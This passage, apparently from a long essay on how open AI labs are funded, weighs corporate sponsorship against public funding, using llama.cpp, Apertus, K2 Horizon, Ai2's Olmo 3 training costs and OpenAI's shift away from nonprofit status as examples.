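a year more than its rivals before the lab gains by leaving. If *K* is $600,000 and *T* is three years, that comes to $200,000 a year. A lab that had paid full price from the start would be stuck in the same way. It would, however, have had more reason to compare suppliers first.

The best evidence on this route comes from llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 so that people could use Meta's LLaMA without an expensive Nvidia graphics chip. Lee and colleagues sorted the 7,681 changes the project had accepted by March 2026 by the part of the program affected and by the author's employer. They then read company announcements, blogs and the project's discussions to work out why each company took part.

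Individuals made roughly 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, while companies and the core team made a growing share. Volunteers didn't necessarily do less, since the project grew a great deal over the same period. But companies now do much more of the work in a project that began as a way to work without them.

Nvidia's work on llama.cpp's Vulkan code is the clearest example of steering. Vulkan is a standard that lets programs use graphics chips from any manufacturer. Nvidia's engineers contributed almost nothing to this code until late 2024, but by 2026 they were making about half of the changes. One change added support for a feature that exists only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all manufacturers could follow. Lee and colleagues conclude that Nvidia was changing a neutral part of the program to favour its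 own hardware.

They are probably right about the motive, but the harm is less obvious. Code that makes Nvidia's chips faster doesn't make other chips slower, and other companies were free to do the same for theirs. AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese chip maker, wrote thin layers of code that let their chips use work others had done for Nvidia's. Nvidia's contributions did affect which improvements arrived first.

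Meanwhile, few companies took on some of the less attractive work, the same kind of free-riding that troubled OpenSSL. Across 69 families of models, the typical developer had contributed nothing to the code that lets llama.cpp run that developer's models, and developers as a group made only 6.7% of the changes to that code. Most of the rest came from the core team, community members and a few companies with a particular stake in the program.

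The study shows that companies steer their contributions towards their own products in at least one important open AI project. But it covers only one program for running models, and the pattern might differ for training. Widder co-wrote both the study and the argument it extends, so the study is not an independent check on that argument.

### Withdrawal of support

A sponsor that supplies much of a lab's budget can do serious damage simply by stopping. If the lab spends *B* a year, the sponsor supplies a share *s* of that, and the lab has reserves *R*, then it can carry on unchanged after the sponsor leaves for

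*R* / (*s* × *B*) years.

A lab with a $3 million annual budget, half of it from one company, and $500,000 in the bank could cover its costs for four months if the company withdrew. That could happen while the lab was training a model, and a half-trained model is of little use.

Sponsors have sometimes withdrawn money as a punishment. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a case in which law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Imperial Tobacco, which had regularly supported the law faculty's annual conference, then withheld its money.

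More often a company would leave because its business had changed, and open-source software offers some experience of that. *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (2016) reports that about 200 firms contributed to the cloud software OpenStack. Several competed directly, including HP, Canonical and Rackspace, which all sold public cloud services based on it. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) lists studies of the companies that leave OpenStack and of those that dominate its development.

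Losing a sponsor is more dangerous for a project when that sponsor does most of the work. If ten companies each write a tenth of a program, the others can probably absorb the loss of one, but if one company writes most of it, work may stop when that company leaves. An open AI lab with two or three sponsors is much closer to depending on one company than OpenStack as a whole was. The risk is therefore plausible, but there are too few such labs to say how often losing a sponsor would force one to close.

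Money can also run out without anyone withdrawing it. Gerganov founded ggml.ai in 2023 with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Lee and colleagues think this gave llama.cpp some years of independence but not an organisation that could maintain it indefinitely. In February 2026 Gerganov and his core team became employees of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models. llama.cpp kept its open-source licence, and the announcement presented the move as a source of long-term support, which may well prove correct.

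But the project now depends on one employer's plans. Hugging Face itself had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid depending on a single dominant investor.

### Hiring staff away

Nonprofit labs can lose staff to companies that pay far more, as Ai2 has. Employees of EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

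The record for universities is longer. Ruff, who chairs the Linux Foundation's board, reports a study in which Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities from 2004 to 2018. Of these, 149 went to companies and 62 founded start-ups. The universities they left then produced fewer AI entrepreneurs, particularly among master's and PhD students and when the departing professor had worked on deep learning. A lab that loses a senior researcher may likewise lose the people that researcher would have trained.

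The 2026 AI Index found that the recent increase in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into academic jobs. Ruff acknowledges this but still thinks that industry attracts the most senior people more strongly than academia does.

Losing staff to companies is a serious problem for open labs, but it is a weak argument against sponsorship, because a company can recruit from a lab it has never paid. Sponsors may have an advantage, because their engineers work with the lab's staff and learn who is good, but none of these figures compares departures from sponsored and unsponsored labs. A lab could even use a sponsor's money to raise salaries and keep people.

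### Use of the project's good name

Tobacco companies could point to the research they had funded when they went to court. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received grants from the Council for Tobacco Research. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies use academic partners in much the same way.

The cases cited as evidence of dependence vary in strength. In one of the more telling ones, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Another involves the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. Some of its nonprofit members concluded that they had no power in it and that their presence mainly made it look legitimate. The human rights organisation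 Access Now left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

The weakest example is the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about ethical problems at the companies that fund it. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that this is partly from fear of losing that money, but they concede that there may be other explanations.

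They also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI's ethical and social effects and found 17 relevant pieces. Ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to a large technology company. The sample is tiny, and the definition of a tie is broad enough to include old consulting work, so this is weak evidence that the authors were repeating the companies' views.

An open AI lab would be a useful ally for a company facing questions about its market power. The sponsor could present its gift as proof that it supports competition, and the lab might hesitate to object. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes a related practice, "open washing", in which a company discloses just enough to improve its reputation without letting others reproduce its work. The individual cases show that companies do use academic allies in politics, but it is much less clear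 whether this changes any policy or keeps the allies quiet.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of sponsorship reply that a funding tie doesn't by itself show bias, because a company might fund researchers who already agreed with it. To tell whether the money changed their views, one would have to follow the same researchers before and after they gained or lost a sponsor and compare them with similar people whose funding stayed the same. Neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor Gnewuch and Ruas did that.

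This reply is more convincing for a single lab than for a whole field. If companies fund only researchers who share their interests, those researchers may all be sincere, but their kind of work will still grow faster than the rest. Technology companies also accept the critics' reasoning when a rival is paying. Google, for example, questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that had criticised it, because Oracle funded the group.

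Any dominant funder can create dependence. The late Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 and endowed it with $125 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A lab that relies on one rich donor is vulnerable if that donor's plans change. Foundations also change their priorities, and governments cut budgets. A critic can answer that a foundation has no chips to sell, so its money doesn't bring the same commercial pressure. That is a good answer to concerns about hardware and lobbying, but a foundation can still withdraw its money.

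The last reply is that refusing company money could prevent useful research. Abdalla and Abdalla favour "sequestration", a proposal from research on conflicts of interest to end, or at least severely curtail, financial relationships between industry and researchers. They accept that much company-funded work has been useful, and under this policy some of it would not happen unless another funder paid for it.

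### EleutherAI's refusal

Researchers and hobbyists on Discord, a chat service, started EleutherAI to build an open alternative to GPT-3 after OpenAI, by then no longer simply a nonprofit, had kept that model closed. EleutherAI became a nonprofit itself in early 2023. Its leader, Stella Biderman, told the Chronicle that a prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million for it, over 30 times its annual budget of less than $3 million. She declined the offer, which would have required EleutherAI to give up its 501(c)(3) status, the legal form of an American charity.

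The offer differed from sponsorship because investors usually expect a profit, so EleutherAI would eventually have needed something to sell. It has accepted corporate money on other terms, and its funders included the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI, alongside Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. Its refusal therefore supports the view that a lab can accept gifts from companies as long as it doesn't become a company itself, which is a narrower view than the critics'.

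EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models because, Biderman says, others with far bigger budgets do so. It studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains datasets and software that other researchers use. At its existing spending rate, $100 million would have paid for this work for more than 30 years. If it had gone back to building large models, the money would have run out much sooner, and it would have needed investors again.

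EleutherAI has kept its charitable status, but that has not reassured all its donors. When Biderman asks foundations for money, they want to know how they can be sure it won't "pull an OpenAI".

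## The case for public money, and the case for a smaller aim

Some people think an open AI research body has options besides taking companies' money or falling behind. One group wants governments to pay for open AI, much as they pay for telescopes or weather forecasts. Another thinks an open research body can manage on far less money if it leaves the largest models to others.

### Why open source might have to "go public"

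The argument for public funding in Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), *If open source is to win, it must go public*, starts from the same history as the case for sponsors. Sponsors, employers and public subsidies supported open-source software, even though it looked like a community giving things away. Tan and colleagues accept that this arrangement worked very well for operating systems and programming languages, but they think it is breaking down for the largest AI models, because a free copy of a large model is no use to most people until somebody pays to run it.

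Economists call something a pure public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. Downloadable weights more or less fit this description, but the chips that run them don't. A chip busy with one person's question can't process another's, and its owner can charge for it. Tan and colleagues compare open models to a library whose books are free but whose collection has grown so large that visitors must hire a private guide to find anything. In practice, only people who can afford a guide get to read the books.

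Training is therefore only the first cost. Somebody also has to turn the base model into a useful product, work that companies mostly keep to themselves, and then run it every day. Research funders sometimes pay for training but seldom for running a model. One exception is the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that hosts open models so that researchers can study and alter their internal workings. Open developers also get less feedback, because when separate operators run copies of a model, each sees only its own users' questions, and nobody can pool them to improve the next version.

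Companies that release open weights could stop at any time or tighten their licences, as Meta could with Llama. Tan and colleagues conclude that open-source AI will not by itself give the public broad access, and they ask for four things:

- public money for post-training and running models as well as for pre-training;
- access for people outside the large companies, including researchers in poorer countries;
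- control by institutions that answer to the public, which may be universities or nonprofits as well as governments;
- commitments from companies on openness and safety, whether voluntary or required.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "running models is expensive" to "governments must pay for it". Commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that a host can close and a licence can be revoked. That is a fair worry about Llama, but a much smaller one for a model under an ordinary open-source licence, because another host can run the same weights.

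Their case is stronger on training. They write that, as of mid-2025, well-capitalised companies had pre-trained all the strongest and most-used open models. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2-7B.

They also point out that Meta and similar companies would benefit if governments paid to run open models. Taxpayers would then be supplying the complement described in the sponsorship argument, and companies would have even less reason to pay for it themselves. A government could reasonably ask for something in return, which is perhaps the best reason to include company commitments in the list.

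### What public bodies have built

BLOOM, from 2022, is the usual early example of a publicly funded open model. An international research workshop called BigScience trained it on a French public supercomputer, with support from France's national research centre, the CNRS. At 176 billion parameters, it was about as large as GPT-3, although size is a poor guide to quality. BigScience was a temporary collaboration, so it left no permanent laboratory to train a successor.

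Switzerland's Apertus is closer to a continuing programme. ETH Zurich and EPFL, two federal universities, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained both on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. They used only openly available sources and removed data from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to crawl them. They also published the code, the checkpoints and the scripts for rebuilding the training data.

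The main run for the larger model used around 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, excluding failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The centre granted the time, so the researchers did not pay a market price. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, used here for illustration, the repeat would cost roughly $18 million to $27 million, before salaries, trial runs and post-training.

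A year later, users' opinions were mixed. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads, and the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, and AI Singapore chose it as one basis for its South-East Asian models because it wanted to know exactly what the training data was. Liip, a Zurich agency, had not used it for any client and found that even the improved version 1.5, released in July 2026, still strayed too far from its sources. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a firm that builds on Apertus, estimates that the first version was around two years behind the best American models at launch.

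These are users' impressions and can't replace an independent benchmark. But the Apertus team's own tests also found the 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Part of the gap results from the project's principles. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data, which affects performance.

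K2 Horizon looks considerably stronger. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, released the six K2 Horizon models in September 2026. They range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only a few of its many specialised sections for each token. It uses about 24 billion parameters per token, so it costs much less to train than its full size suggests.

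A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for pre-training at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses per token and *D* is the number of training tokens. The table applies the rule to the sizes and token counts in Hernández-Cano and colleagues and in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report by IFM's K2 Team.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations |
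|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The rule works reasonably well for Apertus, whose developers calculated 6.7 × 10²⁴ with a more detailed method. By this estimate, the 375-billion-parameter model needed about a third as much pre-training computation as Apertus 70B, and half as much as IFM's 32-billion-parameter model. All six K2 Horizon models together used about 8.4 × 10²⁴, a third more than Apertus 70B. Later training stages, trial runs and discarded work would add to IFM's total, but the comparison suggests that its lead does not come mainly from using more computation.

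The models were less open at first than the announcement implied. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) found in *K2 Horizon*, a check for the German site KIberblick, that IFM had so far only promised the largest model's checkpoints, data and training code, and that links to the training data did not work. By November, IFM listed 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 collections of code, according to *K2-Horizon*. For the later training stages, IFM offers programs that regenerate the data.

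IFM compared its largest model with four open-weight models released around the same time. It reports that its model came first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks, and that its main weakness was expert-level science. These scores are all IFM's own, and Cornelißen found no independent measurements at launch. IFM also used GLM-5.2 in the comparison, although the weights of GLM-5.3 were available by the end of August.

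K2 Horizon is good evidence that a state-backed body can produce a capable, well-documented model, and quickly, since IFM was only 16 months old. It is less informative about the public control that Tan and colleagues want. They cite parts of the Emirates' AI strategy as an example of "state-corporate fusion", in which a government keeps close control over companies, and distinguish this from services that public institutions provide directly.

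### Companies inside public programmes

Public projects usually involve companies in some way. Apertus works with Swisscom, a telecoms company that the Swiss AI Initiative lists as its strategic partner. K2 Horizon is available through commercial providers, including Amazon's cloud service, according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), the launch notice from WAM, the Emirates' news agency.

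Current AI, a nonprofit that wants to build a free "public option" for AI, has combined government, charitable and corporate money from the start. It launched at a summit in France in early 2025 with €100 million from the French government. Its other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. By July 2026 the backers had together committed more than $400 million, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). France's share is therefore between a quarter and a third.

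Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says its backers are "not investors, they're funders", so they expect no financial return. This removes one source of pressure, but DeepMind and Salesforce still sell AI products and could withdraw their support. Current AI hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years and has commitments for about 16% of that so far.

The United States relies on companies on a larger scale. Eleven of them have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build a national AI platform for science. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* attributes $1 billion of this to Nvidia, $500 million to AMD and $200 million to OpenAI. Large teams applying for part of a separate $293 million in grants had to include a company partner. In the first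 278 awards, companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits.

The pledges are in-kind support, so their dollar value depends partly on how the companies price their own products. They can also tie a public laboratory to a sponsor's hardware as easily as a private laboratory. The Genesis Mission isn't mainly a programme for open models, but it shows that even a very rich government has turned to the industry to help equip its scientists for AI. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia have also funded Ai2 through a joint grant.

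A Canadian project combines public and company money with a more modest goal. Mozilla and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, are building free software that helps hospitals, small firms and public offices run existing open models on their own machines. They have the Canadian government's support and an initial $5 million. Hypertec, which supplies the hardware for the first installations, is adding $1 million, which fits the theory of complements.

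The project also tests the claim that access is more of a bottleneck than the supply of models. Mozilla found that 79% of developers who add AI features use open models, but only 53% of teams get them into regular service. The others run into problems with cost, security, integration and maintenance, and a better model would solve few of these.

### Delay, politics and renewal

Critics of public AI usually begin with the record of government technology projects. They say that officials buy slowly, interest groups capture programmes, and public salaries don't attract the best engineers. Tan and colleagues accept that the worry is valid but point to public successes, including GPS, the early internet, the Hubble Space Telescope and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

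Such a list proves that governments can do this sort of thing, but we can't tell from it how often they succeed, because nobody lists the failures. Even Hubble reached orbit years late with a faulty mirror. Delays matter more for a language model, which loses much of its value if it arrives two years late, than for a telescope, which is still good after a five-year delay.

Slow procurement matters less if the machine already exists, as it did for Apertus. But the machine then limits the size of the model. Apertus 2.0 is now in training and due in 2027. Its co-leader, Imanol Schlag, says in Blick's *Apertus 2.0* that it will be the largest model the Swiss can train on their own infrastructure. A public project that runs out of chips could rent more, as a company can, but it would need a budget for this and would again depend on a commercial supplier.

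Governments that fund a model could interfere with it crudely, but they can also shape it simply by having their own priorities. Sweden's GPT-SW3, for example, concentrates on Swedish and other Nordic languages. Schlag justifies Apertus partly by arguing that Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign AI. This may be a good reason for Swiss taxpayers to pay, but it favours a national model over one that serves researchers everywhere, and several countries may end up paying for much the same work. Tan and colleagues favour a joint venture between countries, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. This would share the cost but give more governments a say.

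A model's builders also have to decide how it should handle controversial subjects. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus to reflect constitutional values on these subjects. Someone could object to a publicly funded model with official-sounding opinions. The best reply is that the team published the charter it used, so critics can read it and developers who disagree can retrain the model. Political influence on a fully open model is still possible, but it is much easier to find.

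Renewal may be the hardest problem for a national programme, because AI competes with the rest of science for the same machine. At full scale, the Apertus run occupied 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in Alps, or 38%. It used 6 million chip-hours, only about 6% of what Alps could supply in a year, but other scientists would have noticed such a large run while it lasted. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that people dispute the allocation. A programme that shares a machine in this way has to justify its allocation again for every generation of the model.

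### Lambert's case for medium-sized models

An open body needs much less money if it doesn't try to match the frontier. Nathan Lambert makes a version of this case in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, which he wrote when he left the institute after working on OLMo's post-training. He asks why OLMo was influential even though it performed far behind the best models, including those of its own size.

He answers that Ai2's best work served as research infrastructure. When a laboratory publishes its whole training recipe, other scientists can study narrow questions that the laboratory would never have had time for. He describes visiting a leading university and meeting many graduate students who were building on OLMo. A slightly better model with a secret recipe would have been less useful to them.

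A fully open release lets researchers do more in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A researcher might give the model a sentence, record the activity in one part of the network, then change that activity and see whether the answer changes. With a fully open model, she can also repeat the test on earlier checkpoints and search the training data for what produced the mechanism she found.

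EleutherAI built Pythia for this kind of analysis. Two years after its release, Pythia had 900,000 monthly downloads, about 30 times as many as the newer OLMo 2-7B. The ratio is rough because download counts include automated traffic and Pythia's may combine several model sizes. Still, many people evidently found an old and fairly small model useful. K2 Horizon offers researchers something similar. IFM trained its 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models on the same text in the same order, and did the same with another pair, so researchers can rule out the training text as the cause of any difference within a pair.

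Lambert also sees a commercial use for medium-sized open models, as cheap tools for particular tasks alongside the best closed ones. Suppose that preparing a specialised model costs *F*, that running it costs *p* for each batch of work, and that a closed model costs *q* for the same batch. The specialised model pays for itself after

*F* / (*q* − *p*)

batches. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that its GPT-6 Astra model reads and $50 per million that it writes, according to Cornelißen, so a batch with a million of each costs $60. If the specialised model costs $5 a batch to run and $55,000 to prepare (both assumptions), it pays for itself after 1,000 batches.

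A user could avoid much of that $60 by choosing a cheaper closed model. If that model did the job for $30, the specialised model would need 2,200 batches to break even. An open body that builds complements to closed models is therefore exposed to other companies' prices, even if it takes none of their money.

An open research body may also need companies' models. In 2024 Ai2's Tülu 3 project set out to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3, starting from Meta's own base model. The paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", so the project had much more influence than its budget would suggest. But Ai2 could do this work only because Meta had released the base model's weights.

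Lambert argues for a smaller aim, but he still tells his former colleagues to stay as ambitious as possible, and he had earlier called for American open models to be the best in the world. These positions are consistent, since a country may need a frontier open model even if not every open laboratory has to build one.

### Findings that need a large model

Lambert concedes that some research requires vast computing power. A small model can also mislead researchers about large ones, as IFM's experience shows. After long training on multi-step tasks, its small models tended to get stuck repeating themselves. IFM added a repair stage in which the 3.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter models learned from examples of their own loops. The recipe for the largest model has no such stage, so someone who had only the small models might have mistaken the fault for a general effect of the training.

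Apertus is another example. Language models sometimes repeat memorised passages word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. The Apertus team used a training method called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so that the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. Earlier tests had used smaller models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method still suppressed word-for-word recall in the 70-billion-parameter model, even of passages that appeared 128 times in its training data. This agreed with the small-scale results, but nobody could have been sure it would without training a large model.

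The effect of size is easy to exaggerate, however. During pre-training, IFM's largest model had repeated loss spikes, or sudden jumps in its prediction error, and engineers had to roll it back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. At one point, five of the six attempts to get past a particular step failed in nearly the same place. But the number of rollbacks did not rise steadily with model size. The 3.7-billion-parameter model needed one, the 7-billion-parameter model 43, and the 32-billion-parameter model 13.

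Small experiments also predict some things very well. IFM used them to choose the learning rate, which controls how far the algorithm moves the weights at each step. In its small test models, the best rate η fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters,

η ∝ 1 / √*N*,

so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. IFM's settings followed this rule from its smallest model to its largest, according to *K2-Horizon*. Four of the models also improved along nearly the same curve once IFM adjusted for their different final errors, even though the largest of the four had almost ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

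Quantities that change smoothly with scale, such as prediction error, can often be studied cheaply on small models, but faults in behaviour such as looping are harder to extrapolate. A body with a smaller aim can do a great deal of research on the smooth quantities. To study behavioural faults, it needs at least occasional access to a large model whose training it can inspect, and somebody has to pay for that model. Apertus's main run was probably well below the budget of a frontier laboratory, but it used 6 million chip-hours, far more than most university groups can get.

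The gap is also growing in post-training, one of the areas where Ai2 did its most influential work. Lambert writes in Interconnects that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and are falling further back. He wants to fix this outside Ai2, which has been changing direction, but he isn't certain he can do it this year.

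## What keeping up costs, and what open bodies have raised

Even an open body that only occasionally needs a large model must raise far more than the cost of a training run. Developers who publish a cost usually count only the training run and leave out most of what they spent.

### What one model costs

The best public accounts are for Olmo 3, the model family that Ai2 released in November 2025. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says that the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to

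56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

The sum covers everything from the start of pre-training to the testing of the finished reasoning model, including time when the chips did nothing useful. For example, the last round of reinforcement learning took about five days, and Ai2 lost at least one of them to an unstable cluster. Ai2 then continued that round for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1, which adds about $226,000 at the same price.

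The experiments cost much more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts the chip-hours for the whole Olmo 3 series and separates the final runs from development. The last column shows the cost at $2 per chip-hour.

| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, all sizes and variants | 1.49 million | $3.0 million |
| Development | 6.85 million | $13.7 million |
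| Total | 8.34 million | $16.7 million |

Development therefore took 82% of the chip time. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gives the same percentage for exploratory work "in some cases", so it may not hold for every model. But for Olmo 3, a budget based on the $2.75 million figure would have run out long before the final run.

Ai2 used another 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to produce synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models. The table leaves out these hours because Frontier uses AMD chips, and an hour on one isn't equivalent to an hour on an H100.

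Staff probably cost Ai2 at least as much as chips. Ai2 recently offered $159,650 for a postdoctoral researcher in its job posting *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*. If all of its roughly 200 employees earned that, the payroll would be about $32 million a year before benefits. This is a rough guide because senior researchers earn more and many employees don't work on Olmo. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four well-known models, from GPT-3 to Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up most of the rest, and energy only 2% to 6%.

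The same pattern appears at a much larger scale at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and models that OpenAI didn't release.

A final run can therefore look affordable. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model with 120 billion parameters took 2.1 million H100 hours to train. At $2 an hour that is $4.2 million, only about 50% more than the largest Olmo 3 cost. But OpenAI could draw on what it had learned from its closed models, and the 2.1 million hours don't include that earlier work.

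The cost also rises from one generation to the next. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts Olmo 3's total carbon emissions at roughly eight times those reported for an earlier series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Emissions are an imperfect proxy for spending because they depend on the source of electricity, and this count includes hardware manufacturing. But the increase came from larger models and a more complicated development process, both of which also require more money.

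### Yearly budgets

The sums people quote in this dispute cover different things over different periods. Dividing each sum by the number of years it covers makes them easier to compare.

| Sum | What it covers | Division | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's joint grant | Money and equipment to build open models for science | $152 million / 5 | $30.4 million |
| Lambert's 2025 estimate | Access to 10,000 top chips, without staff or data | At least $100 million / 1 (assumed) | At least $100 million |
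| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | Experiments and training, without staff or the cost of serving customers | $5 billion / 1 | $5 billion |
| Nvidia's plan | Open models | $26 billion / 5 | $5.2 billion |

Lambert's figure is a minimum, and a low one if it has to last a whole year. Renting 10,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour costs

10,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $175 million

a year, so $100 million would last about seven months. Buying the chips, or negotiating a discount, could bring the yearly cost down.

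Ai2's grant is large by the standards of open research. EleutherAI's whole annual budget would have roughly covered Olmo 3's final runs. But if Ai2 spent all $30.4 million a year on chips at $2 an hour each, it could keep only about 1,700 running, a sixth of the number Lambert thinks a serious American effort needs. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 164 times as much as the grant provides per year, and that figure has very likely grown in the two years since.

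Lambert's estimate is a better target than $5 billion a year for an open body that wants to train strong models without inventing everything itself. A leading lab runs many projects at once and spends much of its money finding out what doesn't work. By Lambert's estimate, Ai2 has at most a third of the money it needs.

### OpenAI's years as a nonprofit

OpenAI faced this shortage first, and its founders decided that donations could not meet it. They had announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others. The $1 billion figure was partly for publicity. Musk had urged the other founders to announce far more than $100 million so that they wouldn't seem hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI released his emails in 2024 in response to his lawsuit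 against it.

OpenAI says its nonprofit received about $130.5 million in donations, or 13% of the pledge. Musk gave less than $45 million of this. The donations paid for a good research laboratory. OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 shows that it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. An earlier filing shows that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, earned about $1.9 million in 2016. Even as a charity, then, OpenAI had to pay something like an industry salary to get the people it wanted.

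In 2017 OpenAI's founders estimated that the compute needed to build an AI as capable as people at most work would cost billions of dollars a year. Musk left the board in February 2018 after the founders failed to agree on who should control a for-profit version. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". All the donations OpenAI ever received would have covered 48 days of spending at $1 billion a year.

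In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The arm could raise money from investors and give employees shares, but it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, nearly eight times the total donations. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the for-profit arm into a conventional company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26%.

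This history, often cited as proof that a nonprofit can't stay at the frontier, is strong evidence that one organisation with unusually rich backers couldn't raise enough money, but weaker evidence about openness. Money wasn't the only reason OpenAI became less open. In January 2016, a month after the pledge and before anyone had calculated how much money OpenAI would need, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI. Musk replied "Yup". The founders also stood to gain from a company that could give them shares, and OpenAI published its account of the decision while defending itself in court.

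Outside estimates put the final training run for GPT-3, in 2020, at a few million dollars, which a nonprofit with $130 million could have afforded. It could not also have afforded the generations that followed, or kept its researchers once companies were offering them shares. A nonprofit that settled for publishing and studying GPT-3 might have been useful, but donors never had the chance to fund that cheaper plan.

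### Ai2 and its funders

Ai2 has kept publishing its models. Before the joint grant of 2025, most of its funding came from sources connected to Paul Allen. His company Vulcan funded it from 2014, and his estate took over after his death in 2018. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. The 2025 grant also gave Ai2 some independence from these sources.

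A foundation with $3.1 billion could pay for OpenAI's research compute at the 2024 rate for about seven months before running out of money. If it instead spent 5% of its assets a year, a common rate for American foundations that intend to last, it would have $155 million a year for all its causes, which include bioscience and the environment as well as AI.

Olmo 3 was about the best that Ai2 could do with these resources. *Olmo 3* describes the 3.1 reasoning version as the best fully open model with 32 billion parameters, based on Ai2's own tests. It was far from the best model overall, and K2 Horizon is now a fully open competitor at the same size. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, but delayed it when it got the chance to train a larger model. He adds that Ai2 had been too slow to react to reasoning models, even though its own earlier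 work was similar. After Olmo 3 came out, he never managed to start another big post-training project there.

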